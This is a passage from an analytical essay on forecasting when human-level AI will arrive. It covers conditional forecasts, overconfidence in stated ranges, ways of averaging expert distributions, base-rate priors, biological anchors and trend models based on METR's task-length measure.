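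Predicting a vote also differs from giving a probability. If every panellist expects a quarter of the panel to choose the fastest of three scenarios, nobody has said that this scenario has a 25% chance. The institute revised an earlier report after critics objected that it blurred this distinction.

80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* argues that a definition of AGI used on the forecasting website Metaculus is both too strict and too loose. It is too strict because it requires robotics, which may arrive later than AI able to do remote office work, and too loose because it does not require the ability to carry out long projects or have new scientific ideas. An AI could therefore transform most office work without meeting the definition, or meet it and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

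Next, the forecaster should give the years by which the event has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having happened, because a single date doesn't show how widely the probability is spread. Suppose two people each say in 2026 that human-level AI is "about 150 years away", and both mean a median date of 2176. One is picturing the bell curve from the first section, with 90% of the probability between years 100 and 200. The other thinks that human-level AI has the same chance of arriving in any given year, if it hasn't arrived already.

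| Forecaster | 10% date | 50% date | 90% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident in 100 to 200 years | 2137 | 2176 | 2215 |
| Constant hazard | 2049 | 2176 | 2524 |

The 10% dates, which matter most to someone deciding whether to prepare now, are 88 years apart. Adamczewski recommends that survey summaries report at least two points on the distribution, not just the median. For the 2023 survey of AI researchers, he suggests saying that full automation is unlikely (20%) by 2048 but probable (80%) by 2103.

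A range without a probability is almost as hard to use as a single date. For *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023–2026*, a blogger collected researchers' dates and had to guess that every range was an 80% interval. If a researcher meant a 50% interval, the chart makes them look far more certain than they were.

The forecaster should also state the chance that the milestone never arrives, either because the machines prove impossible to build or because people decide not to build them. Without that number, readers cannot tell whether there is any date by which the forecaster thinks arrival is 90% likely. Someone who gives "never" a 15% chance has no such date, because they think the probability of arrival will not exceed 85% however long people wait.

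Forecasts usually depend on conditions, such as no major war and no halt to research. The forecasting group Sentinel gave a range of 2028 to 2050 for superintelligence, an AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task. The middle of its forecasters' median dates was 2039. Under the question's terms, they had to assume that neither governments nor developers would slow the work and that no catastrophe would interrupt it.

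To turn such an answer into an ordinary forecast, someone has to estimate the chance that the conditions hold. If C means that they hold, the chance of arrival by a given year is

P(arrival) = P(C) × P(arrival if C) + P(not C) × P(arrival if not C).

Suppose the conditions have a 70% chance of holding, and superintelligence would have a 50% chance of arriving by 2039 if they do and a 20% chance if they don't. The overall chance is then 0.35 + 0.06, or 41%. The adjustment from 50% to 41% is likely to be larger over a century, because there is more time for something to interrupt the work.

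Finally, the forecaster should say what evidence would change the forecast and by how much. The institute's panellists also predicted results on a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR estimates the length of the longest software tasks, in hours of expert human work, that a system can complete with at least 80% success. The median superforecaster gave a 50% chance that this length would reach eight hours by 2028. Someone who gives AGI a 40% chance by 2050 might say in advance that reaching eight hours by 2028 would raise their forecast to 50%.

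If the eight-hour result is as likely as not, a forecaster who would raise the forecast from 40% to 50% after seeing it must lower the forecast to 30% if it doesn't happen, because the two possible later forecasts have to average to the present 40%. For the same reason, a sceptic who says that no result in the next ten years could justify an earlier date must also accept that ten years of failure would be no evidence for a later one.

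Such evidence can arrive quickly. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the best system's result was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model.

A forecaster who includes all these parts might replace "about 150 years" with this statement: "Using the institute's definition, as judged by a majority of a future expert panel, I give a 10% chance by 2080, a 50% chance by 2176 and a 15% chance of never. This assumes no world war and no ban on research. If AI can do half of today's office jobs by 2035, I will move my 50% date to 2100." Other people could check this forecast, bet on it or find a contradiction in it.

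### From a conditional median to an ordinary one

A summary of a forecast can easily omit a condition, as the institute's 2026 survey shows. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that they do, the median expert gave a 25% chance of it happening by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. In its heading, the institute leaves out this assumption and writes that experts have "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050".

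Treating these figures as one person's forecast, multiplying by 80% removes the condition.

| Year | Chance if AGI is recognised before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

So this person thinks AGI will probably not have arrived by 2050. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.5 ÷ 0.8). That happens between 2050 and 2065, in about 2057 if the probability is spread evenly over those years.

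The other 20% covers both arrival after 2100 and "never", which the survey does not separate. If at least half of it belongs to dates after 2100, there is a date by which arrival is 90% likely, though it could be very distant. Otherwise, no such date exists. Even if the whole 20% fell between 100 and 200 years from now, arrival in that period would be only 20% likely. The figures imply a hazard of roughly 2 to 3% a year before 2100, about forty to fifty times what someone 90% sure of "100 to 200 years" must believe for the coming century.

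But the multiplication is only an illustration, because the 80% and the 2050 are medians across a panel and may come from different people. Here is a panel of three whose answers have the same medians.

| Panellist | Chance before 2100 | Median date if before 2100 | Chance by 2050 if before 2100 | Overall chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80% | 2070 | 20% | 16% |
| Second | 30% | 2050 | 50% | 15% |
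| Third | 95% | 2035 | 90% | 86% |
| Median | 80% | 2050 | 50% | 16% |

Multiplying the panel's medians gives 40%, but the median of the three overall forecasts is 16%. To avoid this error, the institute would have to multiply each person's answers before taking the median.

### Why stated ranges are too narrow

People who give ranges usually make them too narrow. McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv (2008), in *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, put 40 questions to 92 students at the University of California, San Diego, and 43 information technology professionals. Half the questions were about the university and half about the technology industry, so each group was expert in only one subject. Participants gave low and high values that they were 90% sure would contain the answer. The researchers told them to expect about four misses in 40, but their ranges missed about 24 times.

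Expertise helped only slightly. On questions with percentages as answers, experts' ranges contained the truth 44% of the time and novices' ranges 41%. The experts' ranges were centred closer to the right answer but were also narrower, so they missed it almost as often. In a second experiment, 136 students guessed that the experts' ranges would contain the truth about 75% of the time. A listener who hears an expert give a narrow range of dates is likely to overestimate its reliability too.

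Earlier studies found that 90% intervals contain the true value 30% to 60% of the time, and some of the shortfall is due to how the questions are asked.

| People and question | Stated confidence | Truth inside the range |
|---|---|---|
| Students and IT professionals, facts and figures | 90% | About 40% |
| Executives, stock market returns | 80% | 36% |
| One range requested | 80% | 39% |
| Each end requested separately | 80% | 57% |
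| Experts who first gave a range and then rated their confidence | 80% | 68% |

The executives' figure comes from *Managerial Miscalibration*, for which Ben-David, Graham and Harvey collected more than 13,300 forecasts over ten years. The philosopher Matthew Mandelkern and a co-author cite the difference between asking for one range and asking for each end separately. Both methods should give the same interval, so part of the apparent overconfidence comes from how the question is asked. The result in the last row comes from a study quoted in Overcoming Bias' *How To Survey Confidence*. The researchers asked for realistic low and high values without setting a confidence level, then for a best guess, and finally for how likely the range was to contain the truth.

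People may also narrow a range because they want to be useful. In an example from McKenzie and colleagues, a house sells for $525,000. Many people would prefer an estimate of $480,000 to $520,000, which just misses the price, to one of $200,000 to $800,000, which includes it but is of little use to a buyer. An expert who gives a range of "5 to 500 years" for human-level AI risks sounding ignorant, although a narrower range may be harder to justify.

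Soll, Palley and colleagues (2023), in *Overconfidence in Probability Distributions*, offer another explanation. They asked people about quantities that vary, such as commuting times in Philadelphia, and compared the answers with real data. People's distributions were about as spread out as the real ones. The distributions should have been wider, because someone who does not know the typical commute may center the distribution in the wrong place. Participants knew they lacked this knowledge but did not widen their distributions enough to account for it.

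A forecaster of AI can easily make the same mistake. Suppose the arrival date has a standard deviation of 30 years around her best estimate if her theory of how research advances is right. Errors in the theory could shift that estimate with a standard deviation of another 40 years. Together these give a standard deviation of 50 years, the square root of 30² + 40². A 90% interval based only on the 30 years will contain the true date about 68% of the time.

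The error can be larger than that. Soll and Klayman (2004), in *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, found that ranges were sometimes only 40% as wide as they needed to be. On a bell curve, a 90% interval that narrow contains the truth 49% of the time, close to the results of many experiments. If "100 to 200 years" were too narrow by the same factor, the correct 90% interval would run from 25 to 275 years, and the chance of arrival within a century would rise from 5% to about a quarter. This correction is rough because participants answered questions such as when a hot-air balloon first flew, and no one has measured the error for dates a century away.

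Professional economic forecasters have far more practice and regular feedback, yet they also make this error. The Irish Times' *Professional forecasters can't forecast* (2024) reports on a study of 16,559 forecasts made since 1968. The forecasters were 53% confident on average and right 23% of the time. When they claimed to be certain, they were right two-thirds of the time.

Liberty Street Economics' *Are Professional Forecasters Overconfident?* (2024) uses the same long-running American survey but reports more mixed results. For forecasts one to two years ahead, squared errors were two to four times as large as the forecasters' own distributions implied. With errors that large, a 90% interval would contain the true value only 59% to 76% of the time. For forecasts less than a year ahead, the forecasters were slightly too cautious. The estimates are imprecise, and for inflation they are compatible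 with good calibration at the longer horizons. Still, economists seem to allow too little for the extra uncertainty of a second year, which is a bad sign for forecasts 100 to 200 years ahead.

### Combining several people's dates

Asking several people can help, but the method of combining their answers can create false confidence. Suppose Anna thinks human-level AI will arrive between 2030 and 2050, Ben between 2060 and 2100, and Clara between 2150 and 2250, and each thinks every year in their range is equally likely. One method averages the dates by which each person gives a 10% chance of arrival, then does the same for 50% and other probabilities. Another averages, for each year, the three probabilities that human-level AI will have arrived by then.

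| Forecast | 10% date | 50% date | 90% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 2032 | 2040 | 2048 |
| Ben | 2064 | 2080 | 2096 |
| Clara | 2160 | 2200 | 2240 |
| Average of dates | 2085 | 2107 | 2128 |
| Average of probabilities | 2036 | 2080 | 2220 |

Averaging dates gives an 80% interval of 43 years for three people who disagree by more than a century. It puts over 60% of the probability between 2100 and 2133, when all three are sure the machine will not arrive. It also gives the machine no chance of arriving by 2050, although Anna is certain it will. Averaging probabilities instead keeps a one-in-three chance that the machine arrives within Anna's range of dates.

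Cooke explains why this happens in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence* (2022). When people average dates, the width of the result depends on how wide the individual forecasts are, not on how far apart they lie. If Clara moved her whole range a thousand years later, the combined interval would move later but would still be 43 years wide. When people average probabilities, the variance of the result is the average of the individual variances plus the variance of the individual means, so disagreement widens the forecast.

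Cooke compared the methods on 49 studies, in which 530 experts had answered 580 test questions with known answers, on subjects from ice sheets to obesity. He used a statistical test that rejects an accurate set of distributions one time in twenty. It rejected the averages of dates (or of whatever quantity the experts were estimating) in 28 studies, and the averages of probabilities in two, about as many as chance would produce. A third method, which gives more weight to experts who did well on the test questions, had the best overall score in 40 studies. That comparison favors the third method, because Cooke scored it on the same questions he had used to set the weights.

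Lichtendahl and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* (2013). For forecasts of American economic growth and inflation, averaging the quantities themselves worked better, even when the average of probabilities was already overconfident. Economists use much the same data and tend to forecast similar figures, so averaging probabilities may not widen the combined range in a useful way. Forecasts of human-level AI look much more like those of Anna, Ben and Clara, so averaging probabilities seems safer there.

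Averaging dates is also difficult in practice. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, some respondents named the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of being able to do every occupation. Their median answer was 70 years away, but Adamczewski's table gives a mean of about 784,000 years, because a few people entered enormous numbers. Someone who puts the chance of "never" above 50% has no date to enter, but their probabilities can still be averaged with everyone else's. If one person in three gives "never" a 60% chance, that adds 20 percentage points to the group's combined probability of "never".

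Some forecasters prefer the geometric mean of the odds, which gives more influence to extreme answers. If one expert puts the chance of arrival by 2040 at 10% and another at 0.1%, the ordinary average is about 5% and the geometric mean of the odds gives 1%. *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for the ordinary average when someone has no idea which of two experts to trust. The geometric mean suits people who believe the sceptic can tell 0.1% from 1%, but the evidence on narrow ranges gives little reason to believe that. It also fails when one expert answers 0%, because the combined forecast is then 0% whatever the others think.

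Adamczewski takes the median, with "very low" confidence that it is the best choice. The median gives the same answer whether it is taken of dates or of probabilities, and one absurd number barely affects it. But with Anna, Ben and Clara, it returns Ben's forecast, and in the real survey it produces a more concentrated distribution than averaging probabilities does.

A combined forecast doesn't show how much respondents disagree. Adamczewski found that one large group put the chance of every occupation being automated by 2080 or 2100 near 0% and another put it near 100%, so an average between them describes hardly anyone's view. He therefore recommends publishing the range of the middle half of the answers alongside the combined forecast. For the automation of all tasks or occupations by 2048, that range was 1% to 60%.

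### When no single distribution seems justified

McCarthy wrote in December 1972 that it was "not possible to give a definite answer" about the time to human-level AI. Some people would go further and say that the evidence does not support any probability distribution. In 1937 the economist John Maynard Keynes wrote of questions such as when a new invention would become obsolete, "We simply do not know." On this view, a person who says 10%, 50% and 90% is making up figures, and averaging them to decimal places makes them look like measurements. A more moderate view allows a forecaster to give a range of probabilities, such as 1% to 10%, without favoring any number within it.

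Cooke notes that some specialists in expert judgement oppose combining experts' distributions unless a policy decision requires it. Another reason not to combine them is that survey answers change so much with the wording of the question. Adamczewski considers the objection that expert opinion on AI dates is "undefined or unstable", so there may be nothing definite to average. He answers that useful results require some aggregation. He adds that people who object to combining questions about tasks and occupations rarely object to combining answers given as years with answers given as probabilities, although the same argument applies.

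A range of probabilities may not settle a decision. Suppose a government should fund a precaution if the chance of human-level AI within twenty years is above 4%. An adviser who says "between 1% and 10%" has not told the government whether to fund the precaution, and either choice treats the chance as if it were on one side of 4%. That is a good reason to choose a working number, but it is not evidence that the number is accurate. If a small change in the number would reverse the decision, the adviser should say so.

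A forecaster can also use a set of distributions to answer some questions without choosing between them. The median dates in the three readings of McCarthy's range span two centuries, but every reading gives at least a 13% chance of arrival within fifty years, and none gives more than a 25% chance of arrival between years 100 and 200. The forecaster can therefore reject a confident claim that the wait will be 100 to 200 years. Anyone who makes that claim can't also object to using a single distribution, because the claim requires a very definite one.

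## What do base rates and models say about distant dates?

Anyone who confidently claims that a technology is 100 to 200 years away must assign nearly all the probability to that one century. For human-level AI, the simplest evidence to start from is that nobody has built it yet, although a minority think it already exists. AI researchers usually date their field from a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, so by 2026 they had been trying for seventy years.

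### Seventy failed years

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace found a way to turn such a record into a probability. He imagined someone who knows only that the sun has risen on each of the past N days. He assumed that the sun has a fixed but unknown chance of rising each day, and that every value from 0 to 1 is equally plausible at first. After N sunrises, the probability of another is then (N + 1)/(N + 2). This is the fraction of days with a sunrise after adding two imaginary days to the record, one with a sunrise and one without.

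For AI, each year counts as an attempt, and so far every attempt has failed. After 70 failures, the chance that the next year fails too is 71/72, the chance for the year after that is 72/73, and so on. When these fractions are multiplied together nearly everything cancels, and the chance of *n* more years without success is

71/(71 + n).

The technology therefore has a 58% chance of arriving within 100 years and a 74% chance within 200, so the chance that it arrives between 100 and 200 years from now is 15%. Someone who is 90% sure that it is "100 to 200 years" away gives that period six times as high a probability.

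However, Laplace's rule is far too optimistic about the early years. Davidson (2021) points out in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* that it implies AI researchers in 1956 had a 50% chance of success in their first year and a 91% chance within ten. Its answers also depend on an arbitrary choice of how long each attempt lasts. If each attempt lasts two years instead of one, the chance of success in the first decade falls to 83%, and if each lasts a month, it rises to 99%.

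Davidson keeps the method but replaces the initial 50% with a much lower figure, based on how long comparable projects have taken. He also has to choose how quickly the estimate falls with each failure. On his preferred setting, a first-year chance of 1 in 300 means even odds of success within 299 years, and 70 years without success lower the yearly chance only to 1 in 370. The chance of *n* more years without success is then 369/(369 + n).

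The table applies his method from 2026, with one attempt per calendar year.

| Research begins | First-year chance | Arrival within 100 years | Arrival within 200 years | Arrival between years 100 and 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1956 (Laplace) | 1 in 2 | 58% | 74% | 15% |
| 1956 | 1 in 100 | 37% | 54% | 17% |
| 1956 | 1 in 300 | 21% | 35% | 14% |
| 1956 | 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 16% | 7% |
| 2000 | 1 in 300 | 24% | 38% | 15% |
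| 1650 | 1 in 300 | 13% | 23% | 10% |
| 5000 BC | 1 in 300 | 1% | 3% | 1% |

The figures in the last column above cannot exceed about 17%, whatever the starting year or first-year chance. Changing how fast the estimate falls could raise that maximum a little. It could not raise it above 25%, because the method averages over constant hazard rates and 25% is the most that any constant rate can give.

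A sceptic can use the method to give human-level AI only a 5% chance of arriving in the next hundred years, but this requires a first-year chance of about 1 in 1,830. The median wait from today is then 1,900 years, and the chance of arrival between years 100 and 200 is under 5%. Davidson also argues that if people in 1956 had good reason to expect a long project, seventy years without success should hardly surprise them. A very low probability for the coming decades therefore has to come mostly from a belief, held before anyone began, that the work would take many centuries.

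The low figures in the last column are partly a result of the method. Davidson says it could not represent a belief that AI will probably arrive between 2050 and 2070 but not before or after. It cannot represent a belief in "100 to 200 years" either, so its results cannot refute a forecast based on evidence about how much work remains. But the record of failure alone is no reason to favour the second century from now so heavily.

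### Choosing the comparable cases

Davidson's 1 in 300 comes from four reference classes, and he considers all the arguments weak.

| Reference class | First-year chance it suggests |
|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | More than 1 in 3,000; cautiously 1 in 300; optimistically 1 in 50 |
| Transformative technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020 | Less than 1 in 100, or less than 1 in 300 |
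| Technologies that transformed work and society | Less than 1 in 130 |
| Well-known mathematical conjectures | About 1 in 170 |

He finds the class of ambitious technologies the most relevant. He lists eleven successes, which took a median of 75 years, and then lowers his estimate of the chance of success because the list leaves out fields that failed. He uses the class of technologies that scientists are trying to build now as a check. If the same reasoning, applied to ten such projects, predicted a new transformation every few years, it would be flawed. His class of technologies that have already transformed society has only two cases.

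The conjectures are those in the AI Impacts collection, which have a half-life of 117 years. Davidson thinks these data are the best of the four but the least relevant, because proving a theorem may have little in common with building a mind. He says a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more in either direction.

The starting year is just as open to argument. Davidson considers 2000, when computing power comparable to the brain's first became affordable, and 1650, when philosophers began trying to represent reasoning with symbols. Someone could even start in 5000 BC, because people have always tried to save themselves work. That choice makes human-level AI look thousands of years away, but only because it counts a Bronze Age year as much as a modern one. When Davidson weights the years by population, economic growth or technological progress, all the years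 before 1956 count as between 139 and 220 modern years. The chance of arrival between years 100 and 200 then rises from 1% to 11 or 12%.

Counting calendar years also ignores how much work people do in them, so Davidson tries counting each 1% increase in the total research done so far as an attempt. AI papers had been increasing by about 11% a year, whereas American research overall grew by 4.3%, so AI gets more attempts per year than a typical field. This raises his central estimate of the probability of arrival by 2036 from 4% to 8%. If he instead counts increases in the computing power used to train the largest systems, the estimate is 15%. Faster growth makes earlier dates more likely, but steady percentage growth produces the same number of attempts every year, so it doesn't concentrate the probability in a later century.

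After combining these versions and setting aside an initial 10% for the possibility that AGI is impossible, Davidson estimates an 8% chance that AGI arrives by 2036 and a 20% chance that it arrives by 2100. His estimates for 2100 range from 5% to 35%, which supports the claim that AGI will probably not arrive this century. The remaining probability is spread over many later centuries and the possibility that AGI never arrives.

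A reader commenting on Open Philanthropy's announcement of the report argued for earlier dates. The reader reasoned that the number of people interested in AI forecasting grows over time, so most of them will live shortly before human-level AI arrives, and anyone asking the question now is probably one of them. But people could have reasoned the same way during the AI boom of the early 1980s. The argument also assumes that interest keeps growing until human-level AI arrives.

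### Biological anchors

Davidson deliberately leaves out what today's AI systems can do, although many people consider that the most important evidence. To use that evidence, a forecaster needs some measure of how much progress remains. The oldest measure is the brain's computing power. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the roboticist Hans Moravec used it in 1988 to predict human-level AI by 2010, and in 1999 revised the date to 2040. Around 2000, Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, used the same approach to predict the late 2020s.

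Muehlhauser (2015), in *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?*, gave very little weight to calculations based on the brain's computing power, because estimates of that power differed by many orders of magnitude and most AI scientists he had spoken to thought software would be the harder part. Computers had probably matched the computing power of a honeybee's brain long before, yet nobody could build a tiny robot that looked after itself in the wild. His own 70% interval for the arrival of human-level AI was 10 to 120 years away, and he expected to give a different interval if asked again.

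In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computation it would take to *train* a system with human abilities. She used several "biological anchors" as guesses. One was the computation a human brain performs while a child grows up, and another was the computation performed by all animal brains over the course of evolution. Others assumed a network about as powerful as the brain but varied how long its training tasks would have to be. According to Epoch AI, she spread 90% of her probability over these anchors and kept 10% for the possibility that all of them were much too low.

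Cotra then projected three trends: how much companies would spend on training, how fast computing would get cheaper, and how fast better algorithms would reduce the computation needed. Multiplying these together gives the growth of "effective compute". She could then calculate, for each future year, how much of her probability lay on anchors that somebody could afford by then. Cotra (2022) recalls that this gave about a 15% chance by 2036 and a median date of about 2050. Her forecast was for "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

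Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published in 2026, compares Cotra's inputs with later data. She was close on spending and the price of computing, so she had more or less foreseen the boom in data centres. But she assumed that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, while the later estimate is 200%. Effective compute had been growing about 10.7-fold a year, compared with the 3.6-fold she and Davidson expected.

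Suppose that human-level AI needed a trillion times as much effective compute as the best system of 2020. If effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year, the wait is about 22 years, and if it grows 10.7-fold, about 12. An error in the anchor matters less. If the true requirement is a thousand times higher, the wait grows by only five years at the slower rate and three at the faster one. Critics who attacked the evolution anchor as strange therefore mostly missed the weak point, which is the growth rate. Astral Codex Ten reports that the estimates barely change if one keeps only the most plausible anchor.

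Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on one study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 program had halved about every 16 months over seven years. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers could not practise directly on a system that did not exist. She wrote that she had spent less time on this estimate than on any other major part of the model. Later research found that measured progress can differ tenfold between hard tasks and easy ones, where researchers have already made the simple improvements.

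Several people had warned Cotra of something like this. The blogger Nostalgebraist complained that an elaborate model could depend on one or two rough guesses. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, said the model was overconfident because it used single values rather than distributions for quantities such as algorithmic progress. The model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as many forecasters now favour. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, objected to the whole approach because he expected new methods to make the calculation irrelevant. Astral Codex Ten replies that progress since 2020 has come mostly from scaling up known methods, as Cotra assumed.

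These verdicts compare Cotra's date with newer forecasts, not with an agreed arrival date. They do show that three of her inputs can be checked within a few years, which isn't possible with a claim of "150 years" that gives no inputs.

### Extending the length of tasks

Forecasters can also use the trend in AI's measured abilities, which does not depend on the brain. METR also publishes the length of tasks AI can complete with a 50% success rate, instead of 80%. By spring 2026 the best result was around 16 hours, which is about as long as METR's present tasks can reliably measure. A working year is about 2,000 hours, or 125 times as long, so reaching it takes about seven doublings. That would take 28 months if the length doubles every four months, or 49 months if it doubles every seven.

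The choice between the two rates therefore moves the date by less than two years. The ordinary error in extending a trend grows with time, so it is also modest over such a short period. The date depends far more on whether the trend lasts and whether long software tasks are a good measure of human-level AI.

On the first point, the trend has already changed once. *METR Time Horizons* estimates growth at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. The author expects growth to slow in 2026 or 2027. Part of the recent gain came from spending much more on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, and that share of the budget cannot keep rising so fast. So far, people who expected a slowdown have been too early. Cotra, who now works at METR, published forecasts for 2026 on 14 January, and within about two months she wrote in Planned Obsolescence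 (2026) that those about software engineering already felt "much too conservative".

Extrapolating a trend can give absurd results. The AI Futures Project notes that the leading AI companies' revenue was about $20 billion a year in late 2025 and growing about fourfold annually. At that rate it would reach $100 trillion, most of the world economy, around the end of 2031. Every earlier fast-growing industry levelled off at some point, but the project's forecasters still give this calculation some weight because AI could in principle do every kind of work.

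METR's tasks come from software and related research, where it is often easy to check whether a solution works. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* treats such software engineering (SWE) tasks as a separate category. Its author had seen AI systems complete very large projects of this kind that needed few new ideas. A model can practise millions of times on problems that a computer can mark, but not on a negotiation or a five-year research programme. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* presents both METR's graph and evidence that AI still struggles to run a business.

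The exact length of the target task matters less. Astral Codex Ten argues that human-level AI may not need to handle projects lasting years, since most such projects split into shorter pieces and employees often leave before they finish. Lowering the target from a working year to a working month removes between three and four doublings, or a little over a year at the faster rate. But if success on software tasks does not carry over to other work, AI could reach 2,000 hours on METR's scale on schedule and still be decades away from human level.

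### The AI Futures model and its critics

The AI Futures Project, which published the *AI 2027* scenario, has built the best-known simulation that starts from METR's trend. Its forecasters first guess what task length an AI would have to handle to count as an "automated coder". The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this as the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The forecasters then adjust the trend for a possible slowdown in computing power and staff, and for AI speeding up its own development. Later stages of the simulation estimate how soon AI would match the best researchers at choosing experiments, and how fast it would then improve itself. The program runs many times with different inputs to produce a distribution of dates. The forecasters say data support only some of those inputs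 and the rest are intuitive guesses.

The December 2025 version put the automated coder three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027*. Most of the change came from better modelling of how AI speeds up research, not from new evidence about AI. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, moved the model's median date from late 2030 to mid-2032 to allow for mistakes and a shortage of training data. He gave the automated coder a 10% chance of arriving by mid-2027 and a 90% chance by 2085, which leaves 10% for everything after 2085 and only part of that for 2126 to 2226. However, an automated coder is easier to achieve than human-level AI. By April 2026, Kokotajlo had moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland had moved his by a similar amount.

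Much of the dispute about these models concerns the shape of the trend. The forecasters think each doubling of task length may take less time than the last. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 40 months. On that curve, AI can handle tasks of any length by then, almost regardless of the task length it starts from.

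titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, attacked the earlier model, and in particular argued that its authors had not justified this curve. Lifland checked the critique for factual errors, accepted some of the points and released an updated model. In titotal's view, the update met some of the objections but left most of them standing. The blogger thezvi, in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, welcomed the critique but thought that it sometimes demanded too close a fit to past data. A curve can certainly fit the past badly and still describe the future, but then it needs support from somewhere else.

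The AI Futures Project argues that the trend must eventually bend sharply upwards because a system that beats people at tasks of every length has, by definition, an infinite task length. But this assumes that such a system will exist, which is part of what a sceptic disputes, and it doesn't establish when the bend begins. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, found that changing one input that controls the bend could move the forecast for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. He thinks task length is too poorly defined for anyone to settle that input's value.

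In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Kwa replaces the project's 33 inputs with eight and leaves task length out. His main equation gives the speed at which AI software improves:

speed = (L/(1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β).

Here L is the number of human researchers, C is computing power, S is the efficiency of the software and f is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. If AI does half the tasks, people can concentrate on the other half, which has the same effect as doubling the staff. If AI does 99% of the tasks, the effect is the same as having a hundred times the staff. The exponent α accounts for diminishing returns to labour. It is about 0.2 in the middle of Kwa's range, so a hundredfold increase in labour makes progress only about two and a half times as fast. The exponent β accounts for improvements becoming harder to find.

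The automated share, f, rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. With Kwa's middle values, raising f from 50% to 99% requires roughly a 500,000-fold increase in effective compute. He assumes that software improves fivefold a year and computing power grows 2.6-fold, which together multiply effective compute by thirteen each year. At that pace, the increase takes about five years. His median date for 99% automation is late 2032.

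Kwa concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it. But the inputs to his own model are educated guesses, and he spent about 15 hours on the work. He also doubts that anyone can test the model on earlier years, because AI did too little of the research before 2025. Its agreement with the AI Futures model is weak confirmation, since he built it as a simplified version of that model.

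People can also adjust a model's inputs until it gives the date they already believe. Muehlhauser noticed in 2015 that when he changed someone's mind about one part of a forecast, the person's overall date rarely moved. Kokotajlo, by contrast, forecast a later date for the automated coder than his intuition suggested because the model gave a later one.

### What would produce a wait of 100 to 200 years

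These models could give a distant date if progress became far slower. The table shows how slow it would have to be. The middle column assumes that the recent pace continues.

| Model | Distance to cover | Wait at the recent pace | Pace needed for a wait of 100 to 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task length | From 16 to 2,000 hours | 2 to 4 years | One doubling every 14 to 29 years |
| Biological anchors | Trillionfold growth in effective compute from 2020 | 12 years | Growth of 15 to 32% a year |
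| Kwa's model | Half-millionfold growth in effective compute | 5 years | Growth of 7 to 14% a year |

Underestimating the distance cannot by itself produce a wait of a century or more. If effective compute kept growing 10.7-fold a year for a century, it would increase by a factor of more than 10^100, and computing power would hit physical limits long before then.

A gradual slowdown could produce a wait of 100 to 200 years, but only if the rate of slowing falls within a narrow range. If the next doubling of task length takes four months and each later one takes twice as long as the one before, seven doublings take 42 years. If each takes 2.4 times as long, the total is about 110 years. A factor of 2.7 gives about 205 years, and a factor of 3 gives about 360. A forecaster who is confident of "100 to 200 years" on these grounds would have to know the rate of slowing quite precisely before the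 slowing has begun.

It is easier to imagine progress on the present path stopping. Kwa describes a scenario in which computing power and staff grow more slowly from about 2030, nobody invents a better design, and companies find nothing new worth spending money on. Davidson's later report for Open Philanthropy, on how fast AI might take over economic work, assumes that AGI comes from improving and scaling up current methods, not from discovering new ones. That would be false if progress stopped as Kwa describes. Brooks and LeCun reject this assumption, and if they are right, the dates from all these models are too early.

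Governments could also ban the work, and a ban that held for a century would delay human-level AI by at least that long. But a forecaster who relied on a ban would have to predict politics, including that the ban would end early enough for someone to build human-level AI before year 200.

If current methods can't reach human-level AI, the date depends on how soon researchers find others that can. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance that current methods will never get there, and otherwise expects human-level AI within a century. If they fail, she thinks ten discoveries remain, at an average of 15 years each. As the earlier calculation showed, ten such discoveries give a 72% chance of arrival between years 100 and 200. Her overall chance for that period is 70% of 72%, or about 50%, even though she claims to know how many discoveries remain and how quickly they come.

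To be 90% confident that a technology is 100 to 200 years away, a forecaster would have to be about 95% sure that current methods will fail and, if they do, about 95% sure that their replacement will succeed within that century. Evidence that current methods are failing would not help her predict when their replacement will succeed.

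## How can a forecast for a distant date be tested before the date arrives?

Hardly anyone alive today will find out whether a forecast for 2176 was right. But a forecast that gives a probability of arrival for each year, starting next year, can be scored every year. Other people can also check how forecasters revise their predictions, and forecasters who disagree can look for nearer events on which their predictions differ.

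### A score for every year

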